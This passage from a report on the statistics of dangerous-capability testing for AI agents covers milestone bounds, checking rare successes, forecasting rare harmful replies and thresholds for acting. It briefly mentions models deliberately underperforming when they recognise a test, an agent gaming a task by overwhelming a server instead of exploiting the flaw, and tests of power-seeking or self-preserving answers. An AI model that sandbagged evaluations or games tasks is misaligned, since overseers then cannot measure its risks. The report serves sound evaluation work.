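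When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5 percent interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they graded just the final answer, as an evaluator normally would, it fell outside for seven, and the method consistently estimated too low because agents had found routes that the milestones left out. This happened even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a natural sequence. They expect a larger error on tasks such as debugging a big program, where an agent can fix the faults in almost any order.

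Phuong and colleagues' fallback for milestones that the agent never passes did worse. An expert looks through several of the agent's proposed actions, starting with the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and picks the first that looks useful. The method then multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the position of the chosen action. Even when the top proposal is right every time, each step halves the estimate, so ten easy steps reduce it to 1 in 1,024. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the method's estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were always too low.

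### What a failed attempt erases

Even a correct success rate for one run doesn't give the risk from an agent that keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that this risk depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. They reanalyse the record of ten failures at each of four milestones and ask how many tries at single milestones the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent.

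The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

The calculation starts from the rates that fit the record. At 97.5 percent confidence, the evaluator rules out any set of four success rates that would produce 40 failures less than 2.5 percent of the time. If the four rates are equal, the highest that remains is

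p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%.

With a full reset, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak can end, and each streak has a probability of p⁴, or 0.00602 percent. The risk is therefore at most

(B − 3) · p⁴,

which stays below 1 percent up to B = 169. Adding up the chances for all the places counts some outcomes twice, so the true risk is a little lower. A computer-assisted proof that avoids this, and also checks unequal rates, raises the limit to 185.

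If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. At a success rate of 8.8 percent, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts, just over 1 percent in 11, and above 99.9 percent in 169. So the same 40 failures are compatible with either a negligible risk or near-certain completion, depending on whether the agent can save its work.

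Many real tasks fall between keeping all progress after a failure and losing all of it. If the agent keeps its progress only after passing both milestones in a pair, and otherwise restarts that pair, an evaluator can certify 20 attempts by the same way of counting. A network intruder might lose all its progress when an administrator notices and shuts it out, but it usually loses none after a wrong password guess. Coding agents can save files and notes, so an evaluator should assume that they keep their progress unless the environment prevents it.

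More testing helps far more when failures reset the task. These are the numbers of attempts that a clean sheet certifies for four milestones:

| Failures at each milestone | Every failure resets the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

With a reset, doubling the tests roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone, which divides the chance of four successes in a row by about 16. If the agent keeps its progress, doubling the tests only about doubles the number of attempts the evaluator can certify at a given risk. To certify a risk of at most 0.01 percent over a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures with a reset and 16 million without one.

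The number of attempts certified also depends on the number of milestones. With ten failures at each milestone, three milestones certify 8 attempts with a reset and 4 without, while six certify 222,455 with a reset and 31 without. An evaluator could therefore get a large figure by dividing a task into more parts. The figure is valid only if the agent has to pass every part, and Højmark and colleagues' results show how often agents find another way to complete a task.

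The reset rule also determines where testing is most useful. Suppose an agent must pass three milestones in a row, while a fourth is separate and its progress is saved. With enough attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the fourth eventually, so failures there are weak evidence about the overall risk. The evaluator should divide nearly all the tests equally among the other three.

### Conditions for using the bounds

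All these bounds describe the conditions of the test, and they carry over to deployment only if deployment is similar. Kaur points out that finding no harmful responses on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for a different set. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test, were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 queries from real users. But those users were mostly making ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble what real attackers send. Li and colleagues provide a version of their bound that corrects for differences between the two sets of tasks when the evaluator knows what those differences are.

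With milestones, the prepared starting states must also match those an agent would reach on its own. A person may set up a tidy state that makes the next step easier, or one that leaves out notes the agent would have made. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent's chance at a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier. An agent that learns from its failures violates this assumption.

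The runs must also be independent. If an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of 30 tasks, and the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, 300 failures amount to only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the success rate for similar tasks is then 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Weaker correlation also reduces the information that runs provide. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts in groups of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

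A shared cause of success can remove the benefit of multiplying probabilities across milestones. Suppose that in a few campaigns (complete series of attempts), the agent happens to choose an approach that gets it through every milestone, and that in the rest it fails at all of them. If each of the 40 tests in the earlier example starts afresh, 40 failures show only that fewer than 8.8 percent of campaigns succeed this way. The agent could then have up to an 8.8 percent chance of completing the task in just four attempts, whether or not failures reset it.

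Finally, the evaluator has to get the agent's best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in deployment. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured ability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

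*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. This is true of claims about a model in any possible scaffold. A bound on one specified agent with a specified budget can still be valid, but it may not hold once the agent's tools improve. If better tools doubled the highest plausible rate at each of the four milestones from 8.8 to 17.6 percent, the risk would rise from 1 to about 12 percent over 169 attempts with a reset, and from 0.8 to about 8 percent over 10 attempts for an agent that keeps its progress. An agent with a new scaffold or a larger budget therefore needs a new test.

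## What a few successes can show, and when to act

If an agent succeeds once in ten runs at a dangerous task, and the success is real, then it can do the task under the conditions of the test. Later failures don't change that, but the success rate remains very uncertain. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the rate at which ten runs would include at least one success only 5 percent of the time:

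p_min = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.5%.

The corresponding upper bound is 39 percent, so an attacker using this agent might need two or three tries or several hundred.

A few more successes raise the lower bound considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which puts the lower bound at 8.7 percent. The Decoder reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. So both versions can complete the attack, but the results are only weak evidence that the later one is better.

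### Checking a rare success

A grader that wrongly passes 1 percent of failed runs will report at least one false success in 10 percent of tests with ten runs. With 100 runs the figure is 63 percent, and with 300 it is 95 percent. Searching for a rare ability takes many runs, so it is also likely to turn up grading errors. If the agent's true success rate is 0.1 percent, only about one in eleven of the successes this grader reports is real.

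The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. But if only 1 percent of runs pass, a random sample of 100 runs contains about one pass, which is too few to show how often the grader passes a run it should have failed. A person should therefore check every pass, along with a sample of the failures in case the grader missed a success.

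The first check is to read the transcript, which shows whether the agent did the dangerous task or found a shortcut, as GPT-4o did when it overwhelmed a server instead of exploiting the flaw. The evaluator can then rescore the run by another method, such as inspecting the attacked machine instead of the agent's final answer. If two graders each pass 1 percent of failures and their errors are independent, both will pass only about one failure in 10,000. Two language models with the same instructions will probably share some errors, so adding the second will prevent fewer false passes than this calculation implies.

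Some successes are hard to verify. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies their release) describes a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that can get past DNA suppliers' screening systems. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, and did so only once. Anthropic warns that the grader may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject others that might be valid. Reading the transcript can't show whether the design would work, and building the virus to find out would be dangerous.

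The last check is to repeat the task. Ten new runs will all fail 35 percent of the time if the true success rate is 10 percent, and 95 percent of the time if it is 0.5 percent. So failing to repeat a success is no reason to dismiss it if the transcript confirms it. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a second success, the evaluator needs 29 runs at the higher rate and about 600 at the lower one.

A fixed number of new runs also gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate. An evaluator who instead tests until the first success, then divides one by the number of runs, will overestimate the rate on average. For an agent with a true rate of 1 percent, this estimate averages 4.7 percent, because an early success produces a very high figure.

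### When luck is enough to be dangerous

An agent that succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success in 500. If its success rate is only 0.5 percent, the lower bound after one success in ten attempts, the chance is still 92 percent. Someone who needs only one success can therefore make up for an agent's lack of skill with more attempts, unless something prevents them from making those attempts.

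One obstacle is cost. On average, a success costs the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, describes a serious non-state attacker as having up to €1 million for one operation. At a hypothetical €100 per attempt, that budget buys 10,000 attempts. An agent with a success rate of 0.01 percent would then have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At €10,000 per attempt, the chance would be 1 percent.

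Failures can also end the attack. If every failed attempt has a probability d of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out, the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

If p is 1 percent and d is 10 percent, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is only 9 percent, however many attempts they can make. If d is 1 percent, it is 50 percent. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. We therefore can't infer from Mythos Preview's three successes how it would do against a well-defended company.

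Attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all servers are immune to an agent's attacks, and on the other half each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 1 percent. But an attacker who makes 500 attempts on one randomly chosen server breaks in only about half the time, because more attempts don't help if the server is immune. An attacker who tries 500 different servers once each still has a 99.3 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

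Finally, the user has to recognise a success. An intruder who gains access to a server knows it at once, but a novice with 500 designs for a dangerous substance, five of which would work, may not know which five. If the novice can test only ten, the chance of finding a working one is about 10 percent. The agent's unreliability gives some protection in such cases. In Anthropic's tests, experts found that some of Mythos 5.1's yield and dose figures were guesses, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often. The protection is weaker if the attacker has expert knowledge or a cheap way to test designs.

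Pass@k is the right measure of danger when the user can make k attempts and recognise a success among them. Pass^k is the right measure for work that must be dependable. An agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time is useless for such work but could still be dangerous to a server that permits 500 attempts.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between the two measures for every model it covers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which it suggests is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. That variety is a drawback for a company that wants the same result every time, but it may help an attacker, since attempts that take different routes are less likely to fail for the same reason.

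### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A chatbot may answer billions of queries, far more than a developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published by researchers at Anthropic in February 2025, describes a way to extrapolate from a small test to that scale. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once produces a harmful reply, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. A query that never produced a harmful reply in testing may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and a slightly different query may have one in 100.

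The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also supplies the Gumbel curve for the best of many tries, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B·ln n,

with constants A and B. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extended it to larger n. In an invented example, Q is 0.0045 percent for one query in 100 and 0.67 percent for one in 1,000, so −ln Q has halved from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, Q is 8 percent for one query in 10,000 and 29 percent for one in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries might show no harmful reply, although a much larger deployment would include queries that often produce one.

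To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated small random subsets as the test and larger ones as the deployment. For most experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful reply directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

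The forecasts are usually informative, but some are badly wrong. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If 72 percent of the errors were below one power of ten, the other 28 percent must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000.

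The direction of the errors also matters for safety. The method underestimated the highest risk 34 percent of the time, while the log-normal method did so 72 percent of the time. When no test query had exceeded a chosen danger level, the method's predictions of how often queries would exceed it were off by an average factor of 6 to 7, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method.

A second experiment tested forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under unusual instructions. The average error in the highest probability of such an answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no instruction in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

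The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests and drew their queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The method would also be harder to apply to long agent runs, because the evaluator can't read the probability of a completed network attack from the model's token probabilities. Estimating it by running each of 100 tasks 100 times would take 10,000 runs. For agents, the method is therefore most practical for short actions, such as agreeing to a harmful request.

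### Setting the threshold from the costs

An evaluator who waits for certainty will often act too late, and one who acts on every suspicion will stop many harmless agents. The costs of the two mistakes determine where to draw the line. Let P be the probability that the agent is dangerous, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)·C_f, and doing nothing has an expected cost of P·C_m. Acting is cheaper if

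P > C_f / (C_f + C_m) = 1 / (1 + R),

where R is the number of times a miss is worse than a false alarm. If R is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. Harvey and Liu's trade-off sets one limit for hundreds of strategies, while this rule applies to a single agent.

The evaluator has to combine the test result with what was known before the test, because P, unlike a p-value, depends on both. Suppose that 1 in 100 agents of this kind is dangerous, and that a dangerous agent succeeds in 10 percent of its runs. Harmless agents never succeed, but the grader wrongly passes 1 percent of their runs. A dangerous agent gets exactly one pass in ten runs 39 percent of the time, and a harmless one does so 9 percent of the time. One pass therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.2 and raises P from 1 to 4 percent, just below the threshold.

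A person can then read the transcript to check the pass. If readers confirm 95 percent of the passes from dangerous agents and 10 percent of those from harmless ones, a confirmation raises P to 29 percent, far above the threshold. An hour of reading can therefore change the decision more than the ten runs did. If 5 percent of such agents were dangerous to begin with, the pass would raise P to 18 percent even without confirmation, which would justify acting.

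Different responses have different thresholds, because some false alarms cost much more than others. In this illustration, a miss costs 1,000 units:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Act if P is above |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release for more tests | 1 | 0.1% |
| Limit access to vetted users | 50 | 4.8% |
| Cancel the release | 250 | 20% |

The formula assumes that the response prevents all the harm. If limiting access prevents only half of it, the benefit halves and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent.

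### Precaution and its costs

The case for acting early is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A developer can open access to a model later, but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Tests may also understate what the agent can do. Mythos Preview's performance in the simulated attack was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the AI Security Institute expects a larger token budget to improve it further. The European Commission's code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the available data don't yet allow a full assessment. It also requires developers to add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for tests that failed to bring out a model's best performance.

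Acting on weak evidence also does harm. If the threshold for acting is a 1 in 21 chance that an agent is dangerous, 20 of every 21 agents that only just reach it are harmless. Restricting them denies useful tools to many people, including security staff who would use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings. If an evaluator treats a miss as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero, so no test result could justify a release.

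The reaction to Mythos Preview illustrates the dispute. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This comparison matters when deciding whether to withhold a model, because withholding it prevents less harm if attackers can use another that is equally good. It doesn't show that the ability is harmless, since both models could be dangerous.

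The cost formula supports treating one unconfirmed success as enough reason to delay a release and run more tests, because a delay does little harm and can be reversed. Cancelling the release should usually wait until someone has confirmed the success and considered whether attackers could repeat it outside the test. The evaluator should set the cost ratio before seeing the result, as with the margin in a claim of skill.

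### How developers and regulators report the evidence

Published evaluations state some of the quantities this decision needs, but seldom all of them.

| | Attempts | Threshold | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology tests of Mythos 5.1 | 8 per model on the RNA and virus-shell tasks | Numbers for single tests, a verbal definition for the final decision | 95% bootstrap intervals on some tests |
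| AI Security Institute, simulated network attack | 10 for Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens each | None | Range from the worst run to the best |
| European Commission's code | "Large enough sample sizes" | Measurable risk tiers that each developer defines | A safety margin |

Some of Anthropic's numerical thresholds measure how reliably a model succeeds more than how dangerous it is. In the DNA screening test, a model reaches even the "low concern" level only if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens. A model that succeeded every time for nine of them would stay below that level, although an attacker needs only one pathogen. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the thresholds apply to a model's average over its attempts, but users who can tell which attempt is best can use that one. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants at predicting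 how well sequences work.

Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 on one virology task with a threshold of 0.80, a margin so small that the model may have passed by luck. Anthropic's decision about safeguards didn't depend on this score. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, but "conservatively" applied the safeguards for models that can. This fits the cost formula, because Anthropic acted without waiting for proof. It did not publish a cost ratio or a probability, so outsiders can't check what probability it considered high enough to act on.

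For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relied largely on expert judgement of the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas. It made the same decision for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but objects that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The objection is sound because, unless someone states in advance what result would count as dangerous, each new model can score a little higher than the last without ever triggering a decision.

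OpenAI also defines its highest level of cybersecurity risk, "Critical", in words. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached this level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This definition describes a real danger better than a benchmark score would, but it doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, so it could cover both a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and one that succeeds every time.

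The European Commission's code lists statistical significance, power, repeated tests and inspection of transcripts among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it lets developers choose the number of runs. This is reasonable, since ten runs may be plenty for a common ability and 10,000 too few for a rare one, but it makes two developers' results hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the code's requirements, notes that pass@5 is used in weapons-related tests. An agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so pass@5 can miss an ability that 500 attempts would almost certainly reveal.

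Developers who follow the code must give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1 percent of runs succeed, five random transcripts contain a success only 4.9 percent of the time. The code partly makes up for this by also requiring developers to provide any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and regulators can ask for more samples. Regulators' chance of seeing a rare success therefore depends mainly on whether the developer recognised its importance.

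The code also lets a developer skip some requirements for a model that scores no higher than a reference model already judged safe, within a negligible margin of error. With few runs, a model can get such a score by luck. If the new model succeeds at a dangerous task 30 percent of the time and the reference model 10 percent, the new one will score no higher in 19 percent of comparisons with ten runs each. With 100 runs each, this would be very unlikely. The code calls for a margin wide enough to allow for measurement error.
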